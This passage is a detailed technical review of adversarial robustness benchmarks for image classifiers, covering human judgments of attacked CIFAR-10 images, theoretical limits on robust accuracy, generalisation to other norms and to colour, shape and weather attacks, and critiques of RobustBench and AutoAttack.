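Three judges are too few to show how much people differ, and all three worked on the project. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and put some of the images online as a quiz. In a preliminary test, telling GPT-4 that some images might have been attacked improved its accuracy by about 5%, so its vote also depended on its instructions. A newer model might recognise the labelled object in some of the 727 images.

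The attack did not cause all of the human errors. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 before any attack. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people classified about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly, so they would have made about 300 of their roughly 950 errors without the attack.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the human score slightly too high. If people misread 1% of them, the estimate falls from 90.46% to 89.7%.

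A more serious problem is that AutoAttack built these images to fool the network, and attacks built for one target are usually weaker against another. An attacker who could search directly for changes that confuse people would probably find more of them, so 90% probably overstates people's worst-case accuracy. The comparison is also unfair to the network, which faced an attack designed for it. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that their figures do not show how people would perform if attacked directly.

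The 79.49% is also limited because the 727 invalid images come from an attack on one network. AutoAttack would alter the same photographs differently to fool another network, so the other models on the leaderboard can't be rescored by deleting those 727 photographs from the test set. People would have to judge the altered images for each model separately.

### Small changes that alter what people see

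A larger experiment supports the idea that attacks on robust networks can change what people see, though it used bigger perturbations. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to fool several versions of ResNet-50. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, who then chose one of nine animal categories.

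Changes that fooled an ordinary network hardly affected people. But with changes made against an adversarially trained network, at an l2 size of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The same effect typically required a perturbation about twice as large in people as in the networks.

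An l2 size of 30 is about five times the length of the largest change that the ImageNet leaderboard allows. Spread evenly, it changes every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. The experiment therefore cannot show how many benchmark images are invalid, but it helps explain why invalid images turn up in tests of the most robust models. An ordinary network can be fooled by patterns that people ignore, while fooling a robust one more often requires features that people also recognise.

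Informal evidence suggests that attacks at the benchmark's limit of 8/255 can mislead people as well as models. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two CIFAR-100 images attacked at that limit, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are enough to show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

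The note is mainly about the attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defence. According to the note, that attack used perturbations well above the limit, and within the limit the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test. That is still less than half of the 48% originally reported.

No larger human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images appears to have been published. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people with many robust classifiers, but it used images generated to make classifiers disagree, so it does not show how often AutoAttack makes a test image invalid.

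### Two spheres

Some researchers have argued from geometry that errors are unavoidable in high dimensions, regardless of human perception. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied a task with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

Although the classes are at least 0.3 apart, a classifier with very few errors can still be easy to attack, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any chosen equator. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, a random point's height above that equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image.

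Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from everything else if they form one round cap at a pole. A cap covering 0.1% of the surface starts 3.09 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.056. Half of all points are therefore within about 0.056 of an error, and any other arrangement puts at least as many points that close.

The argument assumes that the data cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre makes no errors, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Learning such a classifier from examples is harder. Comparing each point with its nearest neighbour fails, because a point on the outer sphere is usually about 1.84 from another random point on that sphere but only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere. However, *A Spectral View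 of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces an almost perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

Photographs do not cover a sphere evenly, so these numbers do not carry over to CIFAR-10.

### Images in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used a more realistic setting. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions. Their theorem covers any class whose region fills at most half the cube. Under an l2 limit of ε,

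share of the class at risk ≥ 1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

An image is "at risk" if the classifier gets it wrong or some permitted change to the image would change the classifier's answer. U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube, so it measures how tightly the class is packed. U equals 1 if every combination of pixel values is equally likely, as in television static.

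For static, where U is 1, at least 99.97% of images are at risk when ε is 1. Real photographs are very different from static because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If a class used only half the range of each of 3,072 values, U would be 2^3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, far above the usual l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

The same formula holds for l-infinity perturbations, where it is weaker still. At 8/255, its lower bound on the share of images at risk is 1 − 5.04, a negative number, even for static. If ten equal classes fill the whole cube evenly, a tighter version of the theorem gives a lower bound of 13% at 8/255. That bound disappears if the classes together fill less than about 87% of the cube. Photographs of ten kinds of object must fill far less, since almost every point in the cube looks like noise.

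Shafahi and colleagues could not measure U for real images, but they tested whether high dimension alone makes images easy to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a square block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width doubles the l2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. The l2 length of the image doubles too, so the larger digits are no easier to attack relative to their length. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet classifiers for these digits were far more robust than classifiers for CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of photographs, which means a lower U, explains part of this difference.

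They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and the norm. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class occupies a small enough part of the space.

### Estimating concentration from CIFAR-10 itself

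The results for the spheres and the cube both rely on concentration, the tendency of a small region to have most of the data nearby. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate concentration from real images instead of assuming it. The method searches for a region that contains a small fixed share of the images, representing a classifier's ordinary errors, and has as few other images as possible within epsilon. A classifier could still get the remaining images right under attack.

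*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the search by dividing the space with a flat boundary and treating one side as the errors. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. Concentration therefore accounts for only a few of the roughly 25 percentage points still missing from robust accuracy.

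This method ignores the labels, so the region of errors could consist of perfectly clear pictures of horses. Real classifiers mostly fail on confusing pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, took this into account with CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that many people gave to the CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image as

label uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing another label)

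One study measured how uncertain people are about an image's label. If 60% of people call a picture a cat, its official label, and 30% call it a dog, the uncertainty is 0.7, which is one minus the gap between the two shares. When the study required the region of errors to have a high average uncertainty, the estimated limit on robust accuracy for perturbations of 8/255 fell well below the limit from concentration alone. The study therefore attributes more of the vulnerability to uncertain images than to concentration. Current classifiers tend to make their errors on such images, but a classifier that didn't could exceed the limit.

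### Pairs of images that no classifier can separate

Another approach makes no assumption about where a classifier's errors fall. If an attacker can turn a cat and a horse into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this to calculate a minimum error rate. They compare every image of one class with every image of the other, mark the pairs no more than 2ε apart, and find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. Each pair in that set forces at least one error. With five cats, five horses and three pairs in the set, any classifier gets at least three of the ten images wrong, so the best possible robust accuracy is 70%.

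Using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of two classes, researchers found that l-infinity limits up to 0.1, more than three times 8/255, did not force a classifier to make any errors. The minimum possible error rose above zero only at limits beyond 0.2.

With more than two classes, conflicts can also involve three or more images. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to these conflicts and reports a minimum error of zero on the CIFAR-10 training set, with all ten classes, at an l2 limit of 2.0. Changing each value in a CIFAR image by at most 8/255 gives an l2 change of at most 1.74, so the result also rules out forced errors at the standard l-infinity limit. Trained networks have much higher error rates. In a test with planes, birds and ships, a network trained with TRADES had an error rate of about 60% at an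 l2 limit where the minimum was close to zero.

Both calculations treat a finite set of photographs as if no others existed. A much larger set would contain closer pairs, which could raise the minimum error. A minimum of zero also does not show that anyone could learn the best classifier from the training images, and neither does the earlier finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart.

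*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, which seems to contradict these results. The estimate starts from the Bayes error, the error rate that remains for even the best classifier because some images could belong to more than one class. Allowing perturbations increases this overlap between classes.

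Zhang and Sun compare their limit with SABR's published certified accuracy of 62.84% at 2/255. They derive the limit without reference to any particular classifier, so it should also apply to networks without certificates. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, a much harder test than 2/255. Either AutoAttack misses more than six percentage points of errors on that network, or the estimated overlap between classes is too large. The second explanation is more likely, because that overlap is very difficult to estimate in 3,072 dimensions from a limited number of images.

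### Dividing the missing quarter

If the permitted changes can't turn two test images of different classes into the same picture, a classifier could score 100% on the benchmark. It would have to answer "horse" for every permitted version of a horse photograph, even one that everybody sees as a dog, because the benchmark keeps the original label. Invalid images like that one therefore limit the score only of classifiers that label pictures as people do, which are the kind most researchers want.

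For a classifier of that kind, the human study gives two ways to divide the 26.29 points that the record network lost:

| | Fault of the test | Fault of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the 727 invalid images | 7.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Counting the average person's errors | 9.5 points | 16.8 points |

By either count, roughly two thirds or more of the errors come from the network, and a realistic ceiling on robust accuracy is about 90% to 93%. If attacks aimed at people would make more images invalid, the test's share of the errors should be larger. But even if 1,454 of the 2,629 images were invalid, twice as many as in the study, the network would account for almost 12 percentage points of error.

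Nobody appears to have made the same count for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The perturbation limit on ImageNet is half as large, which should leave more pictures recognisable, but an attack there may only have to make one breed of dog look like another.

The division is also less clear than the table suggests, because invalid images can occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step PGD attack used in training changed one image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". Some of the network's own errors may therefore come from learning wrong labels. The researchers suggest removing such images from both training and the test.

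## What a leaderboard score says about other changes to the image

A RobustBench score measures robust accuracy under one norm at one epsilon. Networks that rank high usually also rank high at a larger epsilon or under another norm, but the ranking poorly predicts how well they resist attacks that bend shapes. When the attack changes, even the leading networks lose at least half of their robust accuracy.

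### Larger limits and other norms

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained for one of RobustBench's tasks. They ran six attacks that most of the networks had not met in training. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, OODRobustBench uses:

- an l-infinity attack at 12/255
- an l2 attack at 0.5
- ReColor, which shifts the colours
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly, so that shapes bend
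- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a trained network's internal features

The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for the network that ranked first in each group:

| | Standard test | Average over the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 (Wang and colleagues) | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | 85.0 | 36.7 |
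| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 (ARES group's Swin-L) | 59.8 | 29.9 |

The l2 network loses the most, partly because its new tests are much harder. They include an l2 attack at twice the usual limit and an l-infinity attack at 8/255, which allows changes with a much larger l2 norm than the usual l2 limit does.

A model's rank on the leaderboard largely holds under other attacks limited by a norm. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line from the standard score to each new score and calculated R², the share of the variation in the new score that the line explains. R² was above 0.7 in every group of models for both a larger epsilon and a different norm, and the match was closer for the larger epsilon.

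The architecture most robust to attacks under one norm may not generalise best to attacks under others. Among the ImageNet networks that Singh and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks, ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem were the most robust to those attacks, but vision transformers with such a stem generalised best to l1 and l2 attacks, which were not used in training.

An attacker who can choose the norm is harder to resist than one who must use a fixed norm. Researchers measure this with union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network withstands every attack on it. One network in *RAMP* (2024) has 44.2% robust accuracy under l-infinity, 66.1% under l2 and 44.4% under l1, which limits the total size of the changes. Its union accuracy is 41.2%, three points below its worst single score, because on some images the network withstands one attack but not another.

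### Training against several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train against several attacks at once. Suppose three attacks on the same training image produce losses of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. Training can lower the average, 0.73, or the maximum, 1.1, or it can pick one of the three attacks at random in each step. Using the average or the maximum multiplies the computation needed for the attacks, because every attack must run on every image, while random choice runs only one attack per step.

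Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained in each of these ways against l-infinity, l2, StAdv and ReColor attacks. They also tested perceptual adversarial training, which limits the training attack by LPIPS. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training | Unaltered images | l-infinity 8/255 | l-infinity 12/255 and l2 0.5, average | ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
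| l-infinity only | 83.4 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Four attacks, maximum loss | 84.0 | 25.6 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Four attacks, random choice | 85.2 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 12.7 |
| Perceptual | 71.6 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 48.4 |

Each method that did better in the last column did worse at 8/255. The l-infinity network is smaller than the others (a ResNet-18 against ResNet-50s), so network size does not explain its lead at 8/255. The gains in the last column are partly due to overlap between training and testing. The networks trained on four attacks were trained on StAdv and ReColor, and perceptual training uses the same distance as PPGD and LPA.

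Making a network robust to several norms is much easier than making it robust to every kind of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) took CIFAR-10 networks trained under one norm and fine-tuned them against several norms for only three passes through the data. The results were competitive with full training for several norms, and networks that were initially robust under l-infinity reached the best union accuracy. Ordinary networks given the same fine-tuning ended up much less accurate and less robust, so training for a single norm provides much of the robustness needed for the others. *RAMP* reports higher union accuracy than Croce and Hein's method from the same kind of fine-tuning.

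### Attacks on colour, shape and weather

The standard score predicts robustness much less well when the attack is not limited by a norm. For CIFAR-10 networks trained under l-infinity, Li and colleagues found an R² close to zero between the standard score and robustness to both StAdv and LPA. Robustness to colour changes, however, did rise with the standard score.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran a larger set of attacks on fewer models. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Some attacks are harder than others, so they compared each defence with a specialist:

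score = 100 × (accuracy of the defence under the attack) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack)

The best defence had an average score of 67.8 across all the attacks. It was trained against l-infinity, l2 and l1 perturbations with extra data. A network trained only against l2 perturbations, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.4.

When each defence was scored on its worst attack, the best score was 3.3. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, that defence was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No defence scored above 38.5 against elastic attacks, which stretch parts of the image.

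The methods behind the CIFAR-10 record helped less here. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to perceptual training, the average score improved but the worst-case score hardly changed. Larger ResNets generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they fitted the training attack too closely.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had already seen this kind of specialisation on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Four of their attacks were new. The fog attack, for example, adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog until the network makes a mistake, and the snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes in the same way. The resulting snow was lighter than random snow but fooled the network more often.

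They trained a ResNet-50 at several l-infinity limits and tested it on l1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor (striped noise) attacks. The two robustness scores compare the network with the best network trained against each attack, where 100 means equally good:

| Epsilon in training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
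| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 tripled the score on attacks not used in training. As the limit increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the l-infinity score kept rising, but the score on those other attacks fell. Training against l2 perturbations gave a higher average score across the six attacks, reaching 50.7 at best.

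### Corruptions without an attacker

RobustBench has a separate track for common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. The score is the average accuracy over all types and strengths of corruption, and the corruptions are not chosen to fool the network.

A model can rank high on that track and still have almost no resistance to an attacker. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which led the track at the time. It correctly classified 96.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of "shifted" ones, a mixture of corrupted images and pictures from other collections. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 1.0%.

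Adversarial training helps with corruptions, but it isn't the best method for handling them. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks, particularly l2 attacks, tended to be significantly more accurate on corrupted images than ordinary networks. However, Wang and colleagues' network, the most robust in the l-infinity group, classified 76.0% of the shifted images correctly, 7.5 percentage points less than CARD-Deck.

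Li and colleagues also attacked the shifted images, as an attacker might do to a camera in fog. Each network needed 80 test runs, so they replaced AutoAttack with the Minimum-Margin Attack, which is about 32 times as fast and gave almost the same scores on ordinary images. The robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network fell from 70.7% on ordinary images to 44.4% on shifted ones, and the ARES group's Swin-L fell from 59.8% to 23.6% on ImageNet. Blur or fog probably lowers a network's confidence before the attack, so a smaller change is enough to cause an error.

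Rankings carried over well in this test, with an R² above 0.9 for most kinds of shift, though the match was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions. But some networks changed rank considerably when Li and colleagues ranked them by the average of the shifted-image test and the six unfamiliar attacks. A network trained with a method called HAT fell from 22nd to 57th of the 396 CIFAR-10 networks in the l-infinity group. Gaussian noise cut its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with nine points for the average network.

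A 2020 network trained with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the length of the network's final features, rose from 70th to third. Its accuracy on the six unfamiliar attacks was 46.2%, about ten points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, although its standard score was 17 points lower. Li and colleagues consider the method promising. But an unusual final layer can weaken an attack without making the network more robust, and nobody has tested these unfamiliar attacks as thoroughly as AutoAttack. An adaptive attack would show how much of the gain reflects real robustness.

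### Lorenz and colleagues' objection to AutoAttack

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that the standard test is too severe to represent real attacks, because changes of 8/255 are so easy to detect that a real system would reject the image. They also doubted that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's apply to larger ones.

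Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns from coarse to fine. It passes the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier that has learned to tell attacked images from unaltered ones. They then measured how often an attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector:

success under detection = share of images that fool the network × share of attacked images that the detector misses

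The table gives the results, in percent, for a detector that sees only the image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| DeepFool | 53.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7 | 48.3 | 46.0 |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, whereas AutoAttack and PGD may use the whole perturbation budget, epsilon. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at lower epsilons and still found the attack easy to detect.

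The experiment is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the table suggests. All the attacked networks had ordinary training, so tiny changes were enough to fool them. DeepFool would have to make larger changes to fool an adversarially trained network, and those might be easier to detect. None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector either, although an attacker who knew about it could search for changes that fool both the network and the detector. If the test used equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, the detector's published scores on CIFAR-10 also imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the unaltered ones.

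The detector was also little better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, so a system that relied on it would still need a robust network. The doubt about small images is harder to dismiss, because AutoAttack became easier to detect as image size increased, and the best network designs and training recipes for ImageNet have differed from those for CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, do not appear to have replied directly to Lorenz and colleagues. Their 2020 paper had already justified the limits on the grounds that a permitted change should leave the true label intact, whether or not a detector could flag it. They call robustness to such changes "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. RobustBench's website also lists benefits outside security, including networks that adapt better to new tasks and are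 easier to interpret.

### Images on which robust models disagree

Robust networks might also be valuable because they respond to images more as people do. Several studies support this. Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs changed what people saw only when the changes were made using a robust network. Other researchers have used images designed with robust networks to control activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, and a 2026 comparison found that these images worked better than ones designed with ordinary networks. In an earlier experiment with digits and CIFAR-10 classes, Golan and colleagues generated images that an ordinary and a robust network classified differently, and people's judgments tended to match the robust network's.

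In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues set robust networks against each other. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes A and B, they searched for an image that the two networks would label differently, by minimising

loss = −ln(probability of A from one network) − ln(probability of B from the other)

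The loss is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 4.6 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.01, so a high probability from only one network is not enough to make the loss low.

Changing pixels freely tends to produce patterns that people can't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the results contained object-like forms. Their search tried 22 inputs per round and moved towards the better ones. It didn't use gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. They produced three images for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes (the classes included lion, race car and container ship), for a total of 1,008 images.

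Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on images built against it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks with people, on images built against the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further RobustBench networks with people, on all images | 67.3% on average |
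| One person with another, on all images | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine viewers with one person | 85.0–86.8% |

The top row averages 50% by design, because the two networks behind each image give opposite answers and a person who picks one of the two classes always agrees with exactly one of them. No network stood out, which is informative because the design allowed one to. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a network whose predictions matched human choices would have scored about 86%, even on images built against it. The other three would then have averaged about 38%.

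Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the four networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement was 48.0% to 52.6%.

The 17 additional networks give a fairer measure of ordinary similarity because nobody had designed the images to mislead them. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, a little over halfway between chance and the rate at which two people agree. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often, though a moderate relationship could go undetected with so few networks.

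These results are consistent with the evidence that robust networks are closer to human vision than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, which could be even further from human vision. The robust networks also did not fail at what they were trained to do, because adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable close to real photographs, and the generated images did not have to stay close to them.

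### Whether the task is worth pursuing

Critics object that few real attackers would keep their changes within a norm bound. Kang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues on this point and give the example of online advertisers, who alter their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. An advertiser has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. The change can be visible as long as people still read the ad, and the advertiser can switch methods whenever the blocker improves.

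The argument for the task is that it is simple. An attacker who can make any change that preserves the label can also make the small ones, so a network that fails at 8/255 would fail against that attacker too. The best CIFAR-10 networks still fail on about a quarter of the images, and it is hard to see how researchers could solve the general problem without solving this part of it. A norm also gives an exact rule, which let researchers expose dozens of defences that did not work.

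But solving the simple task first helps only if the solution carries over to other attacks, and the evidence for that is mixed. Croce and Hein found through fine-tuning that robustness under one norm is a good start towards robustness under several, but Kang and colleagues found that training harder for one norm can eventually make a network worse at resisting other attacks. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical CIFAR-10 network with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255, and predicted that it would average only about 52% on the six unfamiliar attacks. They fitted those lines to networks that scored at most about 71%, and networks trained with a new method might not follow them. If the lines hold, researchers who want broader robustness will have to train and test for it directly.
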